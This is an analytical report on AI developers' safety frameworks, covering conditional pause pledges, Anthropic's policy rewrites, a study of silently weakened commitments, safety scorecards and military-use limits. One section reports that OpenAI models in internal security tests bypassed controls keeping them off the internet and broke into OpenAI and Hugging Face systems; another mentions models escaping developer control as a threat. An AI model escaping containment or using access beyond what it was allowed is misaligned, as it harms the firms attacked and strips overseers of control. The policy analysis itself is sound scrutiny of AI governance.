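Other developers have made their safeguards depend on what their competitors do. OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework allowed it to lower its safeguards if it could rigorously confirm that a rival had released a comparably dangerous system without them. OpenAI would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and remain more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind's February 2025 framework warned that some precautions do little good unless the whole field adopts them, and that the company's own adoption might depend on what others did.

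Meta's February 2025 framework set thresholds for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. A Meta model would therefore not meet those thresholds if a rival's model already offered the same help.

The exceptions in Anthropic's policy widened over time. Version 1.0 allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state racing towards catastrophe, and only after consulting governments. A footnote in version 2.0 also allowed this if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3.0, whether Anthropic must delay at all depends on what its rivals do.

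The policies also differ in their burden of proof. OpenAI had to prove that a rival was careless before it could relax its safeguards. Anthropic has to delay only if it has strong evidence that its rivals are careful, or clear evidence that they are far behind. Companies usually know little about one another's unreleased models, and with poor evidence OpenAI would have to keep its safeguards in place, while Anthropic would not have to delay.

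These clauses can also trigger one another. Suppose OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic all have safeguards that score 100 for strictness, and a fifth developer releases a dangerous model with safeguards that score 40. OpenAI could go down to 45 if it judged that this would hardly raise the overall risk. Google DeepMind would then see two developers below its standard and have less reason to keep to it. Meta could decide that its model no longer enabled anything that other models didn't, and Anthropic could no longer conclude that all its competitors were careful. The industry's standard would have fallen by more than half without any of the four breaking its published policy.

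This is a slippery slope between companies, in which each concession makes the next more likely by changing the facts that the next company's exception depends on. OpenAI's requirement to stay above the weakest rival slows the decline, but standards can still fall in small steps because the minimum drops whenever the weakest rival lowers its own standards.

### When stopping alone does no good

The case for such exceptions is easiest to see with two developers, A and B, who can each pause or continue. Each scores the outcomes out of 10, counting both its own success and the safety of the world. A's score comes first:

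| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 8, 8 | 1, 9 |
| **A continues** | 9, 1 | 3, 3 |

If B continues, A gets 3 by continuing and 1 by pausing. If B pauses, A gets 9 by continuing and 8 by pausing. A therefore continues whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 3, when each would have had 8 if both had paused.

If A promised to pause no matter what, B would continue and score 9, leaving A worse off with 1. Suppose A instead promises to do whatever B does. B would then score 8 if it pauses and 3 if it continues, so it will pause, as long as it believes A and each can check what the other is doing.

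The unconditional promise works better if racing ahead alone is less attractive. Suppose both 9s were 6, perhaps because the developers are afraid of their own models. Once A has promised to pause, B gets 8 by pausing and only 6 by continuing, so it pauses too. Anthropic's original hope was similar. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), the chief executive describes a "race to the top", in which recruits and customers prefer a responsible company and its competitors copy it. By this logic, a careful company can reduce what its rivals gain from being careless.

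So a conditional promise works better when the temptation to race is strong, while an unconditional one may be enough when the temptation is weak. Version 3.0 is conditional, but B would find it hard to rely on. Pausing would not be enough for B to secure a pause from Anthropic, because Anthropic also needs strong evidence about every other competitor and decides for itself whether that evidence is strong enough.

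The table mixes a company's interests with the public's, while Anthropic's stated argument is about the public's. Suppose A's next model has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe and B's has an independent 6% chance. If both go ahead, the total risk is 1 − (0.98 × 0.94), or about 7.9%. If A stops alone, the risk falls to 6%. Stopping would backfire only if A's absence raised the risk from B's model above 7.9%. That could happen if B no longer had a careful competitor to match, or if A's safety researchers could no longer study the most advanced models.

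Such effects are plausible if a careful company leaves the race for good, but less plausible if it stops for a few weeks. The benefit of a pause also depends on the type of danger. If criminals can already use B's model to plan an attack, keeping A's model off the market may prevent very little. But if the danger is that a model escapes its developer's control, each additional model adds a separate risk, and A's pause removes one. If A is well ahead, its pause delays the danger for everyone, which is why Anthropic kept a duty to delay in that case.

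### Anthropic's defence

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it made little sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted by PC Gamer. Anthropic argued more fully in the policy itself that if responsible developers stop and others don't, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace, and the responsible ones will lose the ability to do safety research at the frontier.

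The company also gave reasons that had less to do with its competitors. Anthropic said its danger thresholds were much more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests could not show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were unclear, and more powerful models were available by the time the trial ended.

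Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments to act, but an ambiguous result is poor evidence for persuading them, and the US government had turned its attention to competitiveness and growth. Some of the safeguards for higher levels might also be beyond any single company. Anthropic cited a report in which RAND, a research organisation, described security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". A company required to meet that standard before continuing might have to stop indefinitely.

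Anthropic could have solved this problem quietly by defining ASL-4, which was still largely blank, in a way that was easy to meet and announcing that the rule remained in force. It wrote that this would have undermined the spirit of the policy, and it chose to change the rule openly before reaching those levels. This is the best part of its defence, because the quiet alternative would have been the kind of erosion that is hardest for outsiders to see.

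A board member defended the new policy's flexibility as better than "tying [ourselves] to the mast", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. In Homer's *Odyssey*, Odysseus has his crew tie him to the mast so that he can hear the Sirens without steering towards them. This classic example of a commitment device works because Odysseus knows in advance both what will tempt him and when the danger will be over. Anthropic's position is that it knew neither, so a rule written in 2023, when models did little more than chat, might have forced it to stop for a danger that didn't exist or wait for a safeguard nobody could build.

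Anthropic learned only part of this after 2023. The tests' failure to give clear answers was a new finding, and someone with no stake in the company could accept it. But Anthropic admits it had expected some of the later safeguards to be difficult or impossible to achieve alone, and it had competitors from the start. It also learned that governments would not help as soon as it had hoped. That is a reason to reconsider the promise, but a company's own promise also matters most when governments are not helping.

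### The critics and the replies

A promise to stop constrains a company only when there is a reason to stop. Critics therefore argue that a company that withdraws the promise just as it becomes a constraint never really made one. The timing gives them some support. On February 10, 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that its newest model did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but it added on its policy page that ruling this out with confidence was "becoming increasingly difficult".

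Crossing that threshold required Anthropic to set out the risks of misaligned models and explain how it had reduced them, which the company was already doing voluntarily. It would not have forced a pause by itself. The next threshold, for models that dramatically accelerate AI progress, required safeguards beyond ASL-3. Anthropic withdrew the rule before reaching that threshold, so nobody knows whether the company would have paused.

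Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thanked Anthropic for saying in advance that it would not keep its promises, but argued that it had still broken promises on which people relied. He wrote that this would make it harder for laboratories and governments to trust one another. Amodei's own account of the race to the top shows that some of those people were recruits. He writes that many chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down. If the pause commitment attracted some of those recruits, Anthropic had already received part of its benefit before withdrawing it.

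In Mowshowitz's summary, Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the changes, replies that specific commitments were a mistake and that ambitious goals work better. Anthropic had also always described the policy as a "living document". That phrase fairly covers new tests and better definitions, but applying it to the central promise is a stretch, because outsiders can rely little on a commitment that the company can withdraw whenever circumstances change.

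Anthropic also had options between an indefinite stop and no rule. It could have promised a pause of fixed length, after which it would have to justify going on. It could have required a year's notice before any weakening took effect, so that the people deciding would not know which model the change would affect. Or it could have kept the duty to pause unless it could prove that rivals were careless, as OpenAI did with its safeguards. Each would have met the objection about indefinite stops while still binding the company.

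### OpenAI's halt in August 2026

OpenAI kept a rule much like the one Anthropic withdrew, and had to apply it first. If a model reaches the "Critical" level, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires the company to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards, as quoted in Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026). SiliconANGLE reports that a model is Critical for cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems without human help.

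In July 2026, OpenAI models taking internal security tests bypassed the controls that kept them off the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes this mainly to an internal research model. Separately, on August 7, OpenAI determined that another unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level.

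Reports then appeared that OpenAI had halted a large training run. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) largely confirms them but differs on some details. The company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also postponed its largest planned run of this kind, which had not yet begun. Some Astra training continued under stricter security, while a significant number of other Astra jobs remained paused. SiliconANGLE reported that Astra qualified as Critical, but OpenAI wrote only that it "may".

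This is evidence that a company can keep to a threshold it sets for itself. OpenAI acted on a possibility without waiting for proof, and it reported great cost and delays to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covered. Altman explained the decision by referring to what the company had "always said" it would do, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI slowed down while Anthropic, a leading rival, carried on. Anthropic had said only days earlier that its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary.

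The Hugging Face incident makes it hard to tell how much the threshold contributed. A company whose models have just attacked another firm would probably stop to repair its controls even without a framework. OpenAI told reporters that the new safeguards were not a direct reaction to the incident, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), but its post names both the incident and Astra as causes. The threshold's clearest, though narrower, effect was that after August 7 OpenAI monitored all use of Astra with tools and required its strictest security for work on the model.

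It is also debatable whether OpenAI did everything it had promised. "Halt further development" sounds broader than a two-week pause in one type of training. But OpenAI had to stop only until it had specified suitable safeguards, and it could argue that some Astra work met the new standard. In the same announcement, it said it would revise the framework. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that this came just as its models approached the thresholds. If the new version keeps a duty to halt at a similar level of danger, the revision will look like learning. Astra models were on public sale by November, so the halt delayed them by months at most.

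### Anthropic reaches its own threshold

In the autumn, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and found that the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year before, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

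On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended prospectus that it had met the threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), it based this claim on the models it expected to build, not on those it had. The day before, Anthropic had written that its newest released model probably did not meet the threshold by itself.

By then Anthropic had rewritten the threshold twice. Version 3.4 counts a doubling only if progress is at least twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate without much help from AI. If progress would have slowed to half its old pace but AI restored it, AI would have doubled the speed of research, yet Anthropic would not count the threshold as met, because it wants to detect progress that keeps accelerating. That reason is sensible, and the revision did not let the company avoid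 the threshold, since it declared the threshold met anyway.

The February 2026 change mattered much more. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could not train or deploy a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress unless safeguards stricter than ASL-3 were in place. Less than nine months after withdrawing that rule, Anthropic announced that it had reached a very similar threshold. The new policy required outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report on such models, but it required a delay only if Anthropic was clearly ahead or all its competitors were careful. Amodei has written that leading American companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", which makes a clear lead hard to establish.

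The outside review is also limited, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative from the published version of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing the details would show other developers how to go faster. That danger is real, but without that evidence the public must trust either Anthropic or METR about how close the company is to the situation in which it once promised to stop.

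On November 30, Anthropic slowed down anyway. It delayed the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks, from November to January, and paused the general release of new frontier models, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It planned to use the time to protect its models from theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well they follow human intentions and values. Amodei said that no security incident had prompted the decision and called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race, as quoted in Lotz's (2026) *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

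Karnofsky's side can fairly claim this as support, since a company without a firm rule used its judgement and paused. The pause also weakens the argument that pausing alone is pointless, at least for short pauses. Investors did not punish the company either, as its shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*), although a rise on a single morning may have had other causes.

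Anthropic said it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. The same executives who want to train the model will judge that progress, and if they resume on time, outsiders will struggle to tell whether the safeguards were ready or the company no longer wanted to wait. A rule requiring a six-week pause on reaching the threshold, followed by a published test for resuming, would have set Anthropic back about as much as the delay it chose in November.

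## Counting the changes in published safety frameworks

When Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment in February 2026, it explained why at length. It had already softened part of that commitment in October 2024, but its changelog for that revision left the edit out. The revision replaced a promise to pause or delay with a promise to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until the safeguards were ready. The change was smaller than it sounds, because temporary measures had to give the same assurance as the missing safeguards, and version 2.2 still required a pause in training if security fell short.

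Zhu found this edit in a September 2026 study that measures how often developers loosen their safety frameworks and how often they fail to mention it.

### How the count works

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, and seven of them have issued more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, covering 710 commitments. For each commitment in the older version, Zhu looked for its counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the developer had kept, strengthened, weakened or removed it, or had moved it to another document or a list of non-binding recommendations. Zhu counted commitments with no earlier counterpart as additions.

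Zhu counts only material changes, which alter a commitment in at least one of six respects, such as the threshold or who has to act. Small differences in wording can determine whether a change is material. If a developer promises to test for dangers "including" cyberattacks and biological weapons, Zhu treats the list as part of the promise, so dropping biological weapons is a material change. Dropping an item is not material if the list begins with "for example".

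Zhu then asked whether readers of the developer's own account of the revision would learn that the commitment had changed, and in which direction. Meta announced that its response to a high-risk model had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so that weakening counts as announced. Microsoft wrote that it was adjusting how often it updated its framework, but not that it would now discuss improvements every twelve months instead of every six. Zhu calls this partially announced, because readers learn what changed but not in which direction. OpenAI had promised to keep enabling outside research and government access, but its next version contained only a clause that left third-party evaluation to OpenAI's discretion. None of the twelve items in its changelog mentioned this, so the change counts as silent.

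For *A* announced, *P* partially announced and *S* silent changes, the total is *M* = *A* + *P* + *S*. Zhu defines two silent revision rates:

- strict rate = (*P* + *S*) / *M*
- lenient rate = *S* / *M*

Developers published an account of the revision for eight of the twelve pairs. Those pairs contain 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The strict rate is 252/392, or 64%, and the lenient rate is 118/392, or 30%. Someone who relied on these accounts would have learned the direction of just over a third of the changes and the rough location of another third, and would have missed the rest.

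The other four pairs belong to xAI, which published no account of any of its revisions. Zhu excludes these pairs from the rates. Counting xAI's 88 material changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%.

The rates also depend on how finely Zhu divided the text. If a developer writes only one vague line about changes to its security rules, that could count as one unexplained change or five, depending on whether the rules are treated as one commitment or five. When Zhu grouped the changes by section and counted a section as announced if the developer had announced any change in it, the strict rate fell to 49%.

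### Which way the changes went

Developers weakened, removed or relocated a commitment in 230 (75%) of the 306 material changes that were not additions. The share stays between 67% and 78% when any one company is excluded, so no single company produced this pattern.

But the 75% figure covers only what happened to old commitments, and the developers also added 173 new ones. If every addition counts as a strengthening, the share of weakenings falls to 230 of 479, or 48%. That is too generous, because some additions are only statements that a company "may" do something, and others replace a stricter rule.

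Zhu's count can show which way most edits went but not whether a framework as a whole became safer. Meta's 2026 revision is the clearest example. The framework looks stricter by count because Meta strengthened 13 commitments, weakened 11 and added 57, but one of the 11 changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". Zhu counts that change the same as Microsoft's less frequent discussions.

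Google DeepMind also went against the trend when it moved from version 3.0 to version 3.1 in April 2026. It strengthened ten commitments and weakened six, and its strict silent revision rate of 48% was the lowest of any pair of versions. A safety framework can evidently become stricter under competition. But DeepMind fully announced eight of the ten strengthenings and none of the six weakenings. The only other pair without a majority of weakenings was a small xAI revision with four such changes.

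### Anthropic's version 3.0

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy contained 69 commitments by Zhu's count. In version 3.0, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56 of them, strengthened four and left nine materially unchanged. It also added 26, which makes 86 material changes:

| How Anthropic reported the change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 28 | It replaced a duty to pause training with a conditional duty to delay |
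| Partially announced | 31 | It stopped using a fourfold rise in effective computing power as a trigger for a full assessment |
| Silent | 27 | It stopped promising to keep a list of abilities that might need stronger safeguards |

The strict rate is (31 + 27)/86, or 67%, and the lenient rate is 27/86, or 31%. Anthropic published more than 14,000 words about the revision, but its account contained only three separate items and did not mention that commitments on security audits had moved to a different document.

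Anthropic usually does better than this. It published a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest, version 3.0. Zhu traced one redlined revision, from version 3.0 to 3.1, and found five material changes, all marked in the redline. Anthropic fully announced only three of them in its written summaries.

Across the eight pairs with an account of the changes, developers that listed more separate items tended to leave fewer changes unmentioned (a correlation of −0.58). The length of the account was more weakly correlated with unmentioned changes (−0.24). Eight pairs are too few to establish either relationship, but a long essay about the reasons for a revision does not replace a list of the changes.

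### A threshold without its number

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for models that speed up AI research. In version 2.0, a model reached it if AI progress was "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". DeepMind wrote that it had "sharpened" its definitions in version 3.0, where the wording became "substantially accelerating from historical rates".

Suppose AI progress now runs at 2.2 times its 2020–2024 pace. Under the old wording, an outsider could say this crossed the threshold. Under the new wording, DeepMind could compare it with the pace in 2025 instead. If progress in 2025 was already 1.5 times the older pace, the acceleration is only about 1.5 times (2.2/1.5), and DeepMind can decide whether that is substantial.

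Removing "e.g. 2x" might not count as a material change under Zhu's rule about examples, because the number was only an illustration. The revision still looks like a weakening, because DeepMind also removed the fixed dates and shortened "can or has been used" to "has been used". A model that could speed up research but had not yet done so would no longer qualify.

### Why weakenings are harder to see

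On the strict reading, developers made 130 of 187 weakenings (70%) silently, compared with 28 of 54 strengthenings (52%). Zhu uses this difference to compare two explanations from the study of organisations.

In her work on the Challenger launch, Diane Vaughan described structural secrecy, in which specialists see only their own part of the work. A changelog will therefore have gaps, but it should miss changes that strengthen a framework as often as changes that weaken it.

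Decoupling is a gap between the rules an organisation displays and what it does. John Meyer and Brian Rowan described it in 1977, and Nils Brunsson later called it organised hypocrisy. An organisation that needs outsiders' approval has a reason to advertise new promises and say less about loosened ones. This incentive fits the gap Zhu found.

By a standard test, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. The test assumes that the changes are independent, but the same few people usually describe all the changes in a revision, so comparing within each pair is safer. Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight pairs. If each pair were a coin toss, this would happen in seven or more pairs about 3.5% of the time. Some of the margins were tiny. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the figures were 77% for weakenings and 75% for strengthenings, and there were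 only four strengthenings.

On the lenient reading, the gap almost disappears. Developers did not mention 33% of weakenings and 30% of strengthenings. They are therefore about as likely to mention an area they have loosened as one they have tightened, but less likely to tell readers that they loosened it. "Adjusting" and "sharpened" are examples. This fits a milder form of decoupling than outright concealment.

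It would also fit an innocent explanation. Zhu, who draws no conclusion about intent, raises the possibility that people who write changelogs are simply enthusiastic about the new tools they have built. The subject of a change may also matter. The strict rate was 78% for commitments about governance and 46% for commitments about which dangers to test for. If developers happened to loosen more governance clauses, weakenings would be harder to see even if developers were willing to report them.

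### How reliable the figures are

Zhu was the only person who coded the commitments, working with several language models. Claude models helped with the first pass, repeated it and checked samples. Zhu, who had designed the rules and expected to find silent changes, settled the disagreements. The models agreed almost perfectly with Zhu on whether a change was material, but two of them scored about 0.6 on whether a developer had announced it. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is the agreement expected by chance, and 0.667 is the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions.

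The line between partially announced and silent changes was especially unstable. When Zhu re-examined the disputed cases, the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%, while the strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%. The strict rate is therefore safer to cite. Zhu's final codes show weakenings in 88% of Anthropic's changes to existing commitments, well above the average, which counts against any suspicion of favouritism towards Anthropic as the maker of Claude.

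The study covers no other industry, so it can't show whether two-thirds is a high rate of silence. The rate might be at least as high for building codes or banks' internal policies. The study also measures only changes in text, not in practice. A developer can delete a promise to run a test but still run it, or stop running the test without deleting the promise.

### A duty to list every change

California and the European Union already require large developers to explain revisions, but a general explanation is enough to comply. Zhu found no sign that the California requirement had made changes easier to see. The strict rate was 60% for the three pairs completed before the requirement took effect in January 2026 and 67% for the five completed afterwards, though eight pairs are too few to show whether it made a difference.

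Zhu proposes a duty to list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, in a form readers can check against the text. For Anthropic's version 3.0, the list would have had 86 entries, a modest amount of work for a company that had already written 14,000 words about the revision. Zhu thinks a redline would satisfy the duty automatically, but this seems too lenient, because a redline does not distinguish material changes from punctuation fixes and often leaves readers to work out the direction themselves.

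A developer would still decide which changes were material and could leave out the awkward ones. Outsiders could catch this if they had both versions. The EU's AI Office receives every update from developers that have signed the EU's code of practice, so it could already check their lists. The public doesn't always have access to both versions. For example, the changelog of Anthropic's separate compliance framework describes four versions, but Anthropic has removed the first three from the site where it publishes the document.

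The list should also cover the overall change since the first version, because a developer could report every small cut honestly without showing the total. A company could still weaken its framework under such a duty, but it would have to say so. This matters most for changes that staff, customers or regulators would have opposed had they known.

### Three scorecards

Other researchers have scored companies at a single point in time. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored what the frameworks contain. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, looked for evidence that companies had kept eight promises they began making to the US government in 2023. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades companies on a wider range of policies and conduct.

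| | Safety frameworks | White House promises | AI Safety Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 12 | 16 | 9 |
| Evidence | The frameworks alone | What companies had published by the end of 2024 | Public sources up to June 3, 2026, and a survey |
| Method | 65 weighted criteria, each scored from 0% to 100% | 30 yes-or-no questions | Seven reviewers grade six areas, guided by 37 indicators |
| Highest | Anthropic, 34% | OpenAI, 83% | Anthropic, C+ |
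| Middle | Median of 18% | Mean of 53% | Z.ai, D- |
| Lowest | Cohere, 8% | Apple, 13% | Mistral, F |

Stelling and colleagues work at SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, and took their criteria from older industries such as aviation and nuclear power, so low scores are unsurprising for a young industry. But they also calculated that a company matching the best of its peers' existing promises on every criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Some of those peers may find ambitious promises easier to make because their models are less capable and they are less likely to have to act on them. Companies also earn points for having a process, whether or not it is a good one. SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

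When a company revised its framework during the study, Stelling and colleagues compared the versions. They found that xAI had replaced "would" with "may" throughout and dropped a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards. They reported similar losses at DeepMind, including the missing "2x". This supports Zhu's finding about the direction of the changes, but the two studies are not fully independent because Zhu used some of the same passages to calibrate the coding.

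Wang and colleagues come closest to measuring whether companies keep their promises. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and question and agreed on 76%, then the whole team settled the rest. A zero means only that they found too little public evidence. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, but a company may have good security reasons not to describe its defences. By contrast, many companies earned full marks for labelling AI-made audio and images because they made no models that produce them. It is also hard to show that a company has broken a promise as vague as "protecting children".

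The July 2026 Safety Index concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, in some cases by making them conditional on what competitors do. One reviewer judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios covered the retreat under the headline *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

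Anthropic's grade for its safety framework nevertheless rose from C+ in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), published that December, to B- the following July, after version 3.0 had replaced the pause commitment. Its overall score barely changed, from 2.67 to 2.66 out of 4.3. The grade measures a framework's overall quality, so a company can drop a commitment and still get a higher grade if it improves elsewhere. Reviewers can give credit for detailed threat models and outside reviews, for example, while objecting that the framework's central promise has gone. The panel had also changed, with two reviewers leaving and one joining, and reviewers choose how much weight to give each indicator.

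The Index has other weaknesses as a measure of broken promises. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey. One indicator rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which measures whether they support a policy rather than whether they keep their promises. According to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*, Mistral, which came last, said the framework did not suit a developer of open models, which users can download and modify.

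### Whether the counts show a slope

When developers loosen three existing commitments for every one they tighten, the cause could be either gradual erosion or learning. Zhu recorded whether developers disclosed each change, but not whether they had good reasons for it or what pressure they faced, so the totals cannot distinguish between the two.

If there is a slippery slope, the share of weakenings should tend to stay high or rise from one revision to the next. Zhu traced more than one revision at three companies. At Anthropic, the share rose from 82% in the revision to version 2.0 to 93% in the revision to version 3.0, though Zhu did not trace the two revisions in between. At Google DeepMind, it fell from 74% to 38%. At xAI, the first revision had only one change, and the share in later revisions was 63%, then 25%, then 71%.

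Anthropic's figures are consistent with a slippery slope, but growing competition would explain them equally well. DeepMind's reversal shows that one round of weakening need not lead to another, and xAI's figures follow no clear pattern. Zhu has published the texts and codes with the date of each version, so other researchers could check whether the timing of the weakenings suggests outside pressure.

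## Limits on military use at Google, OpenAI and Anthropic

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all now permit military uses that they once ruled out. Counting edits to a company's rules can show that it loosened them, but not who wanted the change. In military work, the customer is usually easy to identify. It is a government, which can punish a company as well as take its business elsewhere. In February 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop its last two limits on military use, and Anthropic refused.

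### Google's pledge

Google supplied some of the software for Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017 and used AI to analyse drone footage. In spring 2018, about 4,000 Google employees signed a letter to chief executive Sundar Pichai that opened, "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war." About a dozen resigned. In June, Google told staff that it would not renew the contract, and within a week Pichai published a set of AI principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons whose principal purpose was to injure people and surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms.

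The pledge was narrower from the start than what employees had asked for, which was a promise never to build warfare technology. Pichai also wrote that Google would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and search and rescue. Still, that October Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it could not be sure the work would fit its principles. In December 2022 it won a share of the successor contract, worth up to $9 billion, without changing the pledge. Injuring people is not the principal purpose of a cloud service or a general-purpose AI model, so Google could sell both to an army without breaking the pledge.

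On February 4, 2025, Google deleted the list. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, wrote in a blog post that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They wanted companies and governments with democratic values to work together on AI that protects people and "supports national security". In the new principles, Google promises human oversight and respect for international law and human rights. Hassabis and Manyika announced the update to the principles but didn't tell readers that the list was gone. Zhu would probably call this a partially announced change.

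These reasons have more to do with pressure on Google than with anything it had learned. Hassabis and Manyika cited no finding that the old limits had been a mistake. Their argument about democracies could justify dropping the ban on weapons, but it doesn't explain why Google also dropped its ban on surveillance tools that violate international norms.

After Google withdrew from Maven in 2018, the software company Palantir developed it into the Maven Smart System, which the US military and a NATO command now use, according to Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Outside pressure explains Google's later reversal better than a slippery slope does, because the company had refused an early step but still dropped its pledge, about a year after OpenAI removed a similar ban.

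### How OpenAI and Anthropic entered military work

Until January 10, 2024, OpenAI's usage policy prohibited "military and warfare" uses outright. OpenAI then removed those words and said the rewrite was meant to make the policy clearer. It kept a ban on using its tools to develop or use weapons, injure people or destroy property. A spokesperson pointed to work on cybersecurity with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The change has a decent justification, since the old wording would have stopped an army hospital from using ChatGPT to summarise patients' notes.

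OpenAI went further in December 2024, when it formed a partnership with Anduril, a weapons maker, to improve systems that detect and shoot down hostile drones. OpenAI said the work complied with its policies because it was purely defensive, although shooting down a drone destroys property. In June 2025, 17 months after OpenAI had removed "warfare" from its list of prohibited uses, the Pentagon gave it a contract worth up to $200 million to develop AI for office work and for what the Pentagon called "warfighting".

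Anthropic also loosened its limits. In June 2024 it published exceptions to its usage policy that let selected government agencies use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence. It said its bans on weapons design, domestic surveillance and malicious cyber operations would remain. That November it agreed with Palantir and Amazon to supply Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies.

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the fullest public account of what followed. In it, Judge Rita Lin ruled on one of Anthropic's two lawsuits against the government. The Pentagon began using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, in March 2025. It granted Anthropic a top secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. By January 2026,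 Anthropic's policy for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection. RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026) also lists weapons development as a permitted use.

Within 19 months, Anthropic had apparently come to permit uses it had said would stay forbidden. It might reply that a government's cyber operation is not "malicious", but that argument is harder to make about weapons development. The 2024 exceptions show what Anthropic would have refused at that point, so this looks like gradual erosion. Every version of the military policy banned the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare.

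### The case for supplying democratic militaries

The people who made these changes do not regard them as lapses. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) writes of the "existential importance" of using AI to defend democracies and defeat their autocratic adversaries. He calls partially autonomous weapons, like those used in Ukraine, vital to that defence. He lists Anthropic's military work with pride and says it was the first leading AI company to put models on classified US networks.

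Supporters of military work argue roughly that autocratic governments will build military AI whatever American companies do, and that if the best developers stay away, democratic armies will fight with worse tools or buy from less careful suppliers. They add that voters can remove the politicians who direct those armies, and courts can restrain them, whereas nobody elects the executives of an AI company. In principles published in July 2026, OpenAI calls its own change of position an "evolution" and argues that AI can help democracies defend their people while strengthening democratic government.

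On this view, a blanket ban on military work was a mistake, and companies that lifted it had learned from that mistake. This is a serious argument for anyone who wants Ukraine to have better air defences. But it could also justify almost anything a democratic government asks for, including tools to use against its own citizens. Anthropic's defence of Gulf investment had a similar problem because it offered no clear stopping point, though Amodei does offer one for military work.

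He objects to mass domestic surveillance on principle. He says the US government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and that powerful AI could combine them into a picture of anyone's life. He objects to fully autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets with no human involved, mainly because he considers today's AI too unreliable. He accepts that such weapons "may prove critical" one day and says the Pentagon turned down an offer of joint research to make them more reliable.

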